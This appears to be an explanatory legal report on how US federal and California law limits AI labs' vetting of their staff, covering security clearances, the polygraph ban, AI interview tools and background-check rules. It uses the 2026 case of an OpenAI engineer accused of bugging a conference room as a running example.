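# Legal limits on how private employers may vet and monitor frontier AI staff in the United States

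## What a security clearance involves and why a private employer cannot simply copy it

Frontier labs, the private companies that develop the most capable general AI models, are under growing pressure to vet their staff the way the US government vets people who handle its secrets. But they are private employers, and employment, privacy and discrimination law limits how they may vet people and the reasons they may reject them. Some of that law is federal, and much of the rest is California law because most of the labs have their headquarters there.

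The pressure grew in the fall of 2026, after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer. On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse the engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, of planting it, which he denies. The room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which filmed him the following week entering and checking behind the television. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) says this footage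 shows him planting the device, which seems inconsistent with the company having found it five days earlier.

The complaint also alleges that on the day of the filming, the engineer left a bag unattended in another room, and that OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder. That detail comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's press release. He had also allegedly used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and who planted it. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

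In a later memo arguing for his detention, prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. They said the royal repeatedly tried to recruit him and that he answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) adds that he held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12, at the start of parental leave, and that after the arrest a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for his family's flight out. His lawyer says that the official is a relative by marriage and that the engineer's wife left because of a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal 凤凰网 that relays the Wall Street Journal. An engineer who thinks about taking a job in his home country once his shares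 vest has done nothing illegal, so most of this matters only in combination with the recorder.

In October a magistrate judge ordered the former OpenAI engineer held without bail as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). On November 24 the same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026, citing the New York Times). The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. According to Bot Mutiny, prosecutors replied that nobody should presume their investigation was complete. The day after the ruling, they asked to return him to custody, and a hearing was set for December 3 (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release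 of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). Prosecutors now say they have dozens of recordings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government. The trial is due to start on January 20, 2027. He faces a single count of intercepting oral communications, with a maximum of five years in prison, and no espionage charge (Constantin, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, 2026).

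The man the FBI arrested had a background that would have worried few recruiters. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, Washington Post, October 15, 2026) reported that he had attended MIT, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade before he joined OpenAI in a mid-level role in 2025. It also reported that he had a green card, which makes him a lawful permanent resident, a non-citizen who has the right to live and work in the country indefinitely. Export control law treats green card holders as it treats citizens. The arrest set off a public argument about foreign staff at AI companies, and some security specialists now want the labs to vet staff as the government does.

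### How a clearance works

A security clearance is a federal government decision that a person may have access to classified information. People cannot apply on their own; a federal agency has to sponsor them because a particular job requires the access. Before a private company's staff can be cleared, the company must obtain a facility clearance, which requires an agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, to sponsor it for classified work. It may then put forward only as many employees as the work requires. A lab with no classified contract therefore cannot get its researchers cleared, even if the model they work on is very valuable.

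The candidate fills in Standard Form 86, the Questionnaire for National Security Positions, which runs to more than a hundred pages. It covers roughly ten years of homes, schools and jobs, as well as relatives, foreign travel, arrests, drug use, debts and some aspects of mental health. Candidates must list foreign nationals they have had close or continuing contact with in the past seven years and disclose whether any foreign national has offered them a job in that time. If the detention memo is accurate, the OpenAI engineer would at some point have had to answer yes. A knowingly false answer on the form is a federal crime, whereas a candidate who gives a false answer on a lab's own questionnaire ordinarily only loses the job.

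Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then check the answers. They pull credit and court records, and federal law requires police and courts to give them criminal histories. For higher levels of clearance, they also interview the candidate, colleagues, neighbors and sometimes former spouses. The candidate has signed releases that give investigators access to many of these sources.

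An adjudicator judges the file under 13 adjudicative guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence issued the current version in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4, 2017).

| Guideline | Typical concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage, terrorism or the overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends, property or business abroad that could expose the person to pressure |
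| C. Foreign preference | Acts that favor another country, or a concealed foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behavior | Criminal conduct, or conduct that leaves the person open to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, above all lying during the vetting |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, gambling losses, unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving, drinking at work, binge drinking |
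| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, misuse of prescription drugs |
| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Offenses, whether or not they led to a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Mishandling government secrets or a company's proprietary information |
| L. Outside activities | Work for foreign governments, companies or persons that conflicts with the job |
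| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into systems, or evading their security rules |

None of these is automatically disqualifying. Under each heading, SEAD-4 lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that mitigate it, and the adjudicator has to weigh the whole person. Large unpaid debts, for example, count less against a candidate if a layoff or medical emergency caused them and the candidate has dealt with them responsibly. If a candidate has a parent abroad, the adjudicator considers which country the parent is in, what the parent does there, and how likely the candidate is to ever have to choose between the parent and the United States. The adjudicator resolves any remaining doubt against the candidate.

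Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Clearance holders used to face a new investigation every five or ten years, depending on the level. Agencies have been replacing those with continuous vetting, in which automated systems keep checking criminal, financial and other records for new entries. Holders must also report certain foreign contacts and trips. Most clearances do not require a polygraph, but some posts do, mainly at intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA).

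The OpenAI engineer could not have gone through the ordinary clearance process, because a 1995 executive order reserves clearances for US citizens. Non-citizens with rare expertise can get only limited access for a specific program. A lab that copied this rule would quickly get into trouble, since private employers have no general right to hire only citizens.

### Why only the government can grant one

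Only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it can be classified, although nuclear weapons data has its own, wider rule. The President decides who may see classified information, and agencies exercise that authority on the President's behalf. A lab's model weights are usually its private property. The lab can restrict access as tightly as it likes and call the result a clearance, but that label has no legal force.

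A private lab cannot reproduce the deference that courts give to the government's clearance decisions, which they rarely review on the merits. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine refit base after the Navy refused him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had failed to disclose, and past trouble with alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the refusal. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgment for the agencies responsible for them. Refused candidates do get some process. Employees of contractors, for instance, receive written reasons and can usually have a hearing before an administrative judge.

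If a lab, rather than an agency, turned Egan away on the same facts, he could sue under the laws on disability and criminal records, and a judge or jury could examine the lab's real reasons. Several of the 13 headings raise the same problem for a lab. Psychological conditions and alcohol consumption overlap with disability, and foreign influence overlaps with national origin, the country that a person or their ancestors come from. An agency may weigh these matters because it decides under the President's authority over secrets, an authority that a company does not gain by copying the questionnaire.

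### The private employer's starting point

In some ways a private employer has more freedom than the government. American employment is mostly at will, and the California Labor Code makes that the default for any job without a fixed term. Either side can end such a job at any time, even without a good reason. Employers have the same freedom in hiring. A lab can reject a candidate on a hunch, which a clearance adjudicator may not do, and it owes the candidate no investigation, written reasons or hearing.

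In *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp.* (1988), the California Supreme Court considered the case of Daniel Foley, whose employer fired him some time after he reported that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. The court held that firing him for the report broke no fundamental public policy. The legislature has since widened the protection for employees who report suspected crimes, so a court might now decide that point differently. But the 1988 court did let Foley sue on the ground that the company had implicitly promised to fire him only for good cause. His record there and the company's written termination guidelines, which listed grounds for firing and steps to follow, could together amount to such a promise.

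Written criteria, mitigating factors and a right of appeal are the most defensible parts of the government's clearance system, and a lab that wants to vet staff fairly may want to copy them. If it does so without stating clearly that employment stays at will, an employee who loses access and then the job may rely on *Foley* to argue that the lab promised to follow these rules.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government and ordinarily does not bind a private company. It therefore did not restrict OpenAI's security staff when they opened the unattended bag, as long as they were acting for the company. If FBI agents had asked them to open it, the amendment might have applied, because a private person who searches at the government's request can count as its agent.

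Legislatures have then barred employers from rejecting people for certain reasons and from using certain vetting methods. A lab may still call a candidate's former managers, and it may reject him because the interviewer found him evasive. But it may not reject him because his parents were born in Iran, and it may almost never ask him to take a polygraph. Clearance-style screening, a private employer's imitation of clearance vetting, can also produce evidence that the employer rejected someone for an illegal reason. Suppose a lab gives a candidate a long questionnaire, learns that she has had treatment for depression and has brothers in Shanghai, and then rejects her because another applicant codes better. The decision may be lawful, but she can now show that the lab asked about both things and knew the answers. The lab then has to persuade a court that neither mattered, which would be much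 easier if it had never asked.

Congress has legislated on discrimination, chiefly in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Americans with Disabilities Act, and separately on citizenship status, lie detectors and background reports. California adds a broader discrimination statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, along with its own rules on background reports and a state constitutional right to privacy that people can enforce against private companies. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has an ordinance on the use of criminal records in hiring. An employer normally has to comply with all of these, so in practice the strictest rule on a point governs unless a federal statute overrides the state or local one. While these laws limit how employers may screen and treat staff, export control law can require a lab to keep some foreign staff away from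 some technology.

### What the labs say they do now

The labs have been building security departments that draw heavily on government. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a November 2026 Financial Times account that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025 spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. Its offices have turnstiles and "tented spaces," and public and private meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. Meta restricts access further. Other staff cannot enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

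Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, meaning surveillance for signs that staff may leak, steal or sabotage. It has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to monitor its staff. In a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its stock market listing in November 2026, it said that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure employees after they join. A one-time check at hiring does little against such later pressure, which is much of the case for repeated checks. Anthropic did not specify in its statement which records it searches or what it asks candidates, so it is hard to tell how closely its vetting resembles a clearance.

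Hiring figures suggest the same. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, counted 33 insider-risk recruitments at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025, and 22 at OpenAI, up from 9. This secondhand report leaves it unclear whether the counts refer to people hired or jobs advertised. Both companies have also grown fast, so some increase would be expected.

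The same article describes job advertisements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 OpenAI wanted one with at least three years' experience, for $140,000 to $275,000. It now wants a senior investigator with eight years' experience, for a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. That person must be able to work with software that pools security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the company and flags unusual behavior by staff. They must also hold a US security clearance, so OpenAI is relying on the government's judgment of the person who will investigate its other staff. Anthropic's equivalent investigates technical alerts and outside threats to employees, and conducts what the advertisement calls sensitive interviews.

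Most of this is monitoring and physical security, similar to the room search, camera footage and unattended bag that exposed the recorder at OpenAI. Michael Evanoff, chief security officer of the security company Verkada and a former assistant secretary of state, wants companies whose work involves national security to do more before they hire. According to 虎嗅网, he calls for background checks, social and financial due diligence and a review of social media, and then regular checks on employees' finances after they are hired. He would add a polygraph where necessary.

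## Lie detector tests and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act

The polygraph is the only check Evanoff wants that federal law almost entirely bars private companies from using. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 applies to virtually all private employers in the United States and protects their staff regardless of citizenship. It exempts federal, state and local government employers, so the CIA and the NSA can still test their own staff.

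A polygraph records changes in a person's heart activity, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers whether the person is lying by comparing reactions to questions about the matter at hand with reactions to other questions. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, and an honest person afraid of losing a job may react as strongly as a liar.

Congress heard estimates that by the mid-1980s American employers gave around two million polygraph tests a year, many to applicants for ordinary jobs in shops and banks. A 1983 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, had found some evidence that polygraphs worked in investigations of specific crimes, but very little that they worked for screening job applicants. People who failed often had no way to clear their names. Retailers argued that they needed the tests to deal with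 staff theft. Congress banned most screening but, as a partial concession to them, left employers a narrow right to test suspects after a loss.

### What the Act forbids

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* defines a "lie detector" broadly, as a polygraph, voice stress analyzer or any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty of an individual". It defines a "polygraph" more narrowly, as an instrument that continuously and simultaneously records cardiovascular, respiratory and skin-conductance changes for that purpose. Every exception open to private employers covers only polygraphs, so a lab may never use a voice stress analyzer on its staff, even on an employee it strongly suspects of theft.

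The Labor Department's regulations, *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, exclude drug tests, handwriting analysis and written or oral honesty tests from the definition of a lie detector. A lab can therefore give applicants an honesty questionnaire, but a psychological test that reveals a disorder may count as a medical examination under disability law.

An employer may not:

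- require, request, suggest or cause, directly or indirectly, that an employee or applicant take a lie detector test;
- use, accept, refer to or ask about the results of one;
- fire, discipline, or refuse to hire or promote someone for refusing a test or because of its results, or threaten to do so;
- retaliate against someone who complains, testifies or exercises a right under the Act.

The Act's first prohibition covers requesting or suggesting a test, so a lab cannot avoid it by calling its tests voluntary. Under the regulations, an employer can break the Act by leaving a polygraph in the interview room or by suggesting that it may use one. An insider-risk investigator trained at the FBI could break it by asking an engineer whether he would be willing to take a test.

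The second item also covers tests that someone else gave, so a lab that recruits from the CIA may not ask a candidate how he did on the agency's polygraph. The lab can presumably ask whether he holds a clearance, as OpenAI does in its job advertisement for an investigator, even though some clearances depend on a polygraph.

### Tests by the federal government

The U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) allow the federal government to test certain people who work for its contractors.

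| Contractor to | Whom the federal government may test |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Experts and consultants under contract, and any employee of any contractor |
| Department of Energy | The same groups, but only in connection with atomic energy defense work |
| CIA, NSA, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Experts, consultants and contractors' employees, as well as the agencies' own staff and applicants and anyone assigned to a space that handles sensitive cryptologic information for them |
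| FBI | Contractors' employees who work on the FBI contract |
| Any federal agency | Experts and consultants, and their employees, whose duties involve top secret information or a special access program |

In every row, the government must give the test itself. A contractor cannot do it, even at an agency's request. The test must also serve counterintelligence, which roughly means protection against espionage, sabotage, terrorism and assassination. For the intelligence agencies and people with top secret access, other intelligence purposes also qualify.

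The Defense Department exemption is surprisingly wide because, unlike the FBI exemption, it is not limited to people who work on the contract. If a lab sold the Pentagon a chatbot, the Act would not stop Pentagon examiners from testing a researcher who had never worked on the project. But the exemption does not give the Pentagon power to compel her to take the test. The Pentagon would still need authority from its own rules or from the contract.

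These exemptions cover only giving a test, so it is less clear what the lab may do with the result. If an agency withdraws a researcher's access to its program, the lab can move her to other work. But if the lab obtained her polygraph chart and acted on it, she could argue that it had used a lie detector result, which the Act forbids.

### Testing a suspect after an incident

A lab without a government contract has to rely on the exemption for ongoing investigations. It applies to current employees, never to applicants, and it allows the employer only to request a polygraph. The employer must meet four conditions:

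1. It is investigating a specific incident or activity that involves economic loss or injury to its business, such as theft, industrial espionage or sabotage.
2. The employee had access to the property under investigation.
3. The employer reasonably suspects that this employee was involved.
4. Before the test, the employer gives the employee a signed statement that explains all this in detail.

These terms easily cover model weights. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions* treats the misappropriation of trade secrets as a direct loss, and counts computer data, security codes and technical information as property. "Access" means the opportunity to cause the loss or help someone else cause it, so an engineer who could have given a thief the password has access even if he never opened the files.

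Most plans for testing staff would fail on the third condition, reasonable suspicion, which requires an observable fact that points to a particular person. Access alone is generally not enough. The regulations give the example of a jewelry theft in which an employee told to open the safe no earlier than 9 a.m. opens it at 7:30. That can justify suspicion. If the employer had asked him to fetch the piece at 7:30 and he then reported it missing, opening the safe would not justify suspicion unless he alone had the combination and the employer had ruled out every other explanation.

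The statement must identify the loss, describe the employee's access and set out the grounds for suspicion, though it need not name informants. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign it. The employee must receive it at least 48 hours before the test, not counting weekends and holidays, and the employer must keep a copy for three years.

The employee may consult a lawyer before each phase of the test, see every question in writing in advance, and stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, politics, views on race, sexual behavior or lawful union activity, and every question except the baseline ones must concern the incident. A lab testing an employee about missing files could not also ask whether he has debts or relatives in the Chinese army. The test may not go ahead if a doctor provides written evidence of a condition that might distort the results. Each session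 must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five tests a day, which prevents the rapid mass testing that was common before the Act.

Before the employer acts on a bad result, it must interview the employee again and hand over the questions, the charts and the examiner's conclusions. It also needs supporting evidence besides the chart. This requirement offers limited protection, because the evidence of access and suspicion that justified the test can also serve as the supporting evidence. The same evidence can support firing someone for refusing the test, which federal law allows if the employer has met all the conditions. An employer that misses any condition loses the exemption.

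The employer must also keep the results mostly confidential. It may not warn another lab that a former employee failed, and it needs a court order to give the charts to the FBI, although it may report an admission of a crime without one.

The Labor Department can seek an injunction and fine an employer up to $26,262 per violation (the statute's $10,000, adjusted for inflation). Employees and applicants can sue within three years, for themselves and for others in the same position, and can win a job, lost pay and benefits, and legal costs. For a senior researcher, the lost pay could be far more than the fine. Employees and applicants can waive these rights only in a written settlement of a pending complaint or lawsuit, not in an employment contract.

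The federal Act leaves stricter state laws in force, including California's. California's Labor Code forbids private employers to require a lie detector test as a condition of getting or keeping a job. They may request one if they first tell the person in writing that it cannot be required. A San Francisco lab that has met all the federal conditions must therefore also give this notice. Firing an employee for refusing the test would arguably violate California law by making the test a condition of keeping the job, even where federal law would allow the firing.

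### Yearly tests and the search for a leaker

A lab cannot legally require everyone with access to its model weights to pass a polygraph once a year, because there is no incident to investigate. It cannot get around this by declaring a permanent investigation into possible theft, since the regulations exclude investigations that never end. It also cannot bring in an outside examiner, because the Act forbids causing a test indirectly. If the lab tested 200 people, the fines could come to about $5.3 million a year at one violation each. A frontier lab could afford that, but an injunction would stop the testing.

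Under a separate exemption, companies whose main business is providing guards, alarm systems or armored cars may polygraph applicants for jobs protecting certain assets, including proprietary information. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a guard whom a security firm sends to secure a restricted office used only for developing and storing proprietary research data. The firm could have polygraphed that guard before hiring him, but not one it sent to watch the entrance of the same building. The exemption does not let the research company test its scientists or the guards it employs directly. At an AI lab, a security firm's guard outside the room that holds the model weights could therefore have been polygraphed even if nobody working inside had been.

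Suppose a lab's unreleased training plan appears in the press, and 40 people had read it. The leak is a specific incident and probably caused a loss. But the lab has no reason to suspect any one of the 40, so it cannot ask them all to take a polygraph. It has to investigate by other means first. If its logs show that one of them copied the plan to a private account the night before publication, and that person had no need of it that week, the lab can ask them to take the test. Even then, a loss that results from lawful conduct does not count, so the lab would have to consider whether the law protected the disclosure.

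The Act does not restrict the Pentagon, which in 2026 was using polygraphs to look for leakers. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, writes that a 27-year career at the CIA left him wary of the certainty the tests seem to offer.

### The OpenAI recorder

OpenAI had a much better case for a lie detector test than most employers will have, because it was investigating a specific incident. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that someone had installed a hidden audio recorder on about September 28, two days before staff found it.

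It is harder to say whether OpenAI had suffered a loss. People often discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government in the room. But OpenAI had the recorder and its contents were encrypted, so in the first days the company may not have known whether anyone outside had heard anything. The regulations exclude losses that are merely threatened, but only if they are indirect, and the statute lists industrial espionage itself as an example of economic loss or injury. A court would probably accept the bugging of an executive conference room as enough.

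The company would have had to word the statement carefully. In October it had no sign that the engineer had taken weights, code or customer data, so it could not have named their theft as the loss. Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). With evidence of this in October, OpenAI could have named a clearer loss.

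The access condition depends on opportunity, so the engineer's lack of authority to enter the room does not defeat it. His lack of authority also supports reasonable suspicion, because the regulations treat unauthorized or unusual access as one ground for it. Camera footage of him near the room on several days in September was probably not enough on its own, since people often walk past conference rooms. His searches for meeting rooms and their calendars added some support. OpenAI clearly had reasonable suspicion once a camera had filmed him checking behind the television, and the second recorder in a bag with his ID strengthened it further.

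The fourth condition would have made the test a bad idea, because OpenAI would have had to give the engineer a detailed written account of why it suspected him and then wait 48 hours. He was arrested on a Friday with a ticket to Saudi Arabia for the following Monday. Once he learned that OpenAI had him on camera, he could have destroyed evidence or changed his flight before the examiner arrived. OpenAI also did not need a failed test to fire him, because employment at will already allowed that, and the footage was better evidence than a polygraph chart.

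### A test by the police

OpenAI reported the matter to the FBI, and FBI agents may ask a suspect to take a polygraph without following the Act's rules for employers. The employer may cooperate only passively, such as by letting police use a room on its premises or releasing the employee during working hours. It may not run the test for police or reimburse them for it. It also may not test staff to satisfy local police who want employers to do so before they will open a case.

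The regulations also prohibit an employer from receiving information from a police polygraph. A lab whose engineer has taken an FBI polygraph must therefore decide whether to keep him on without asking about the result. If he confessed, the lab may find out only when prosecutors file charges.

### Voice analysis and AI interviews

Many employers now use software that records video interviews and scores the answers. The federal definition of a lie detector depends mostly on purpose, so software that rates how clearly a candidate explains a technical problem is not a lie detector, even if the same recording could help someone judge honesty. But under the regulations, any system that uses voice stress analysis is a lie detector, whether or not it gives an opinion on honesty. A lab that buys an interview tool should therefore find out whether it measures stress in the voice, even if the vendor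 sells it as a test of confidence. California's Penal Code also forbids anyone to analyze voice stress to judge whether a person is telling the truth without that person's prior written consent. An employer that obtained this consent would still be violating the federal Act.

A lab that worries about applicants with false identities, as Anthropic does, might want software that flags deceptive answers. Software that does this from the applicant's voice or face is very likely a lie detector. The law is less clear if a lab gives an interview transcript to its own language model and asks whether the candidate was lying. The purpose is plainly to judge honesty, but the lab could argue that a language model reading text is not a "device" similar to a polygraph, or that the interview was an oral honesty test, which the regulations exclude even when a machine scores it. Courts have not settled either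 point. The second argument looks weaker if the interview was an ordinary one about the job, because the exclusion covers only what people commonly call honesty tests.

Slides from July 2026 showed that the Pentagon was preparing AI to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the government's vetting agency, has since said its polygraph modernization uses no language models, facial analysis or vocal analysis. The agency did not address the models in the slides that look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing. Scientists and national security lawyers had warned that this kind of AI lacks scientific support.

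Most of the litigation has been in Massachusetts, whose law is broader than the federal one. It covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" used to detect deception, as Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* (2025) explains. Every application for a job in the state must also carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful, so the law applies to a San Francisco lab that recruits for jobs in Boston. Violations may cost $500 each, according to the law firm Littler.

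In an early case, described in New England Biz Law Update (2024), applicant Brendan Baker alleged that the pharmacy chain CVS had screened him with video interviews on a platform called HireVue. A federal judge let his claim about the missing notice proceed. The case settled that July, and Baker's lawyers filed two more class actions within two months, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Various firms then filed dozens of suits.

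Employers have won most of the recent rulings. Mozart Saint Cyr, who applied to JPMorgan Chase, complained that the bank's HireVue tool had analyzed his language, tone and facial cues and could rate traits such as integrity. In October 2025 a federal judge dismissed his lie detector claim because he had shown only that the tool could detect lies and had not plausibly alleged that the bank used it to do so. A panel of the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, also appeared doubtful that the tool was a lie detector, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*. In February 2026 another judge dismissed a suit against AT&T by an applicant who complained that a job assessment had told him to answer honestly (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026).

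Amazon lost a ruling two weeks later, largely because of its own wording. HR Dive reports that Amazon had told applicants its Workstyle Assessment "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026) reports that Judge William Young found this enough for the case to proceed. He has not ruled that the assessment is a lie detector. The claim would be weaker under federal law because the assessment looks like a written test.

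Claims based only on the missing notice have become harder to win. The federal judge in the JPMorgan case held that Saint Cyr had suffered no injury that would let him sue over the notice in federal court, and sent that claim to state court. In December 2025, a state judge dismissed a group of such class actions because the applicants had shown no tangible harm, according to *Judge: job applicants can't sue over lie detector violation* (Murphy, 2025). Other state judges need not follow that ruling, and adding the notice costs an employer almost nothing.

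### How often the test is wrong

In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a review of the evidence on screening. It includes an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, and assumes an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is generous for screening. An examiner can set a low threshold for failing the test, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to spare the innocent.

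| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| High | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the low threshold, 1,606 people fail, and eight of them, about one in 200, are spies. The agency would have to investigate all 1,606 or damage the careers of many innocent people. At the high threshold, only 41 people fail, and about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access.

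The results are this poor because the base rate, the share of tested people who are guilty, is only one in 1,000. At the low threshold an innocent person has only a 16 percent chance of failing, but there are 9,990 innocent people, so far more of them fail than spies. A somewhat better machine would still have this problem.

The base rate also helps to explain why Congress treated suspects differently from applicants. Suppose employers test 100 suspects against whom they already have evidence, and 25 are guilty. With the same low threshold, 20 of the guilty and 12 of the 75 innocent fail. Now most of those who fail are guilty. But 12 innocent people in 100 is still a lot, which is a good reason to require other evidence before an employer fires anyone.

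The council's committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their staff. The agencies have kept using it, arguing that much of its value comes from what people say before and after the machine runs. Applicants who expect the examiner to catch them admit to drug use or mishandled documents that no record would have shown, and some people with something to hide never apply. An employee who expects regular tests may also be less willing to take a foreign government's money.

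The committee accepted that testing might deter people and draw admissions, and experiments suggest that people admit more when they think a machine can detect their lies. But the committee found little evidence of how large these benefits are in practice. They also depend on people believing that the machine works, and a trained spy is less likely to believe that than a new graduate. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraphs while he was spying.

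Under the regulations, connecting an employee to a polygraph counts as a prohibited test even if nobody intends to read the results. An employer might be tempted to try this because, if employees make admissions when they believe the machine works, one that did nothing would work nearly as well.

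## Background reports and the candidate's right to know

Background checks, unlike polygraphs, are legal almost everywhere in the United States. The law mostly governs what employers must tell the people they check. Employers' duties are heaviest when they buy a report from an outside company, and light when their own staff make the inquiries. Different rules apply when an outside firm investigates suspected misconduct, because a warning could ruin the investigation. The federal duties come from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA), and California adds its own under the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975.

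| Kind of check | Duties under the FCRA | Duties under the California act |
|---|---|---|
| Report from an outside agency | Separate disclosure, written consent, a copy before any rejection based on it, and a final notice | A fuller disclosure, written consent, and a copy within three business days for anyone who asks |
| The employer's own inquiries | None | A copy of certain public records, usually within seven days |
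| Outside investigation of suspected misconduct | A summary, after any action against the employee | No advance disclosure or consent, but some notice if the employer acts on the report |

### When a dossier is a consumer report

The FCRA covers more than credit. U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1681a* defines a consumer report as information from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", and that is used, or is expected to be used, in decisions about employment, credit or insurance. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates such information, for a fee, to supply reports to third parties. A firm that sells employers dossiers on researchers' co-authors and business partners could therefore be one, even if it never looks at a credit score. Employment decisions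 include promotion, reassignment and retention, so the act protects current staff as well as candidates.

If a background-check firm interviews a candidate's neighbors, friends or colleagues, as clearance investigators do, its report is an "investigative consumer report" under federal law. The employer must tell the candidate about the report within three days of ordering it, and must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry if the candidate asks in writing. The firm may not report damaging information from an interview unless it has tried to confirm it with another source or the person interviewed was the best possible source.

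According to FindLaw's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing and Workplace Misconduct*, the FCRA applies only to investigations by third parties. If a lab's own recruiters call a candidate's former managers and read everything she has published, they have no obligations to her under the act.

### The federal procedure

U.S. Code's *§ 1681b. Permissible purposes of consumer reports* contains most of the steps for an employer that buys a report:

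1. **Disclosure.** Before ordering the report, the employer tells the person in writing that it may obtain one, in a document that contains nothing else.
2. **Consent.** The person authorizes the report in writing, which they may do on the same document.
3. **Copy before adverse action.** If the employer intends to act against the person even partly because of the report, it first gives them a copy and a description of their rights.
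4. **Final notice.** After acting, the employer names the agency, explains that the agency did not make the decision, and tells the person that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

The employer must also certify to the agency that it is following these steps and will not use the report to break equal employment opportunity laws.

Courts apply the first step strictly. In *Gilberg v. California Check Cashing Stores* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an employer broke the rule by putting disclosures required by several states on the same form as the federal one. A San Francisco lab therefore needs separate federal and California forms. It can hand over both with its other hiring paperwork, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, but it cannot put the disclosure in its confidentiality agreement.

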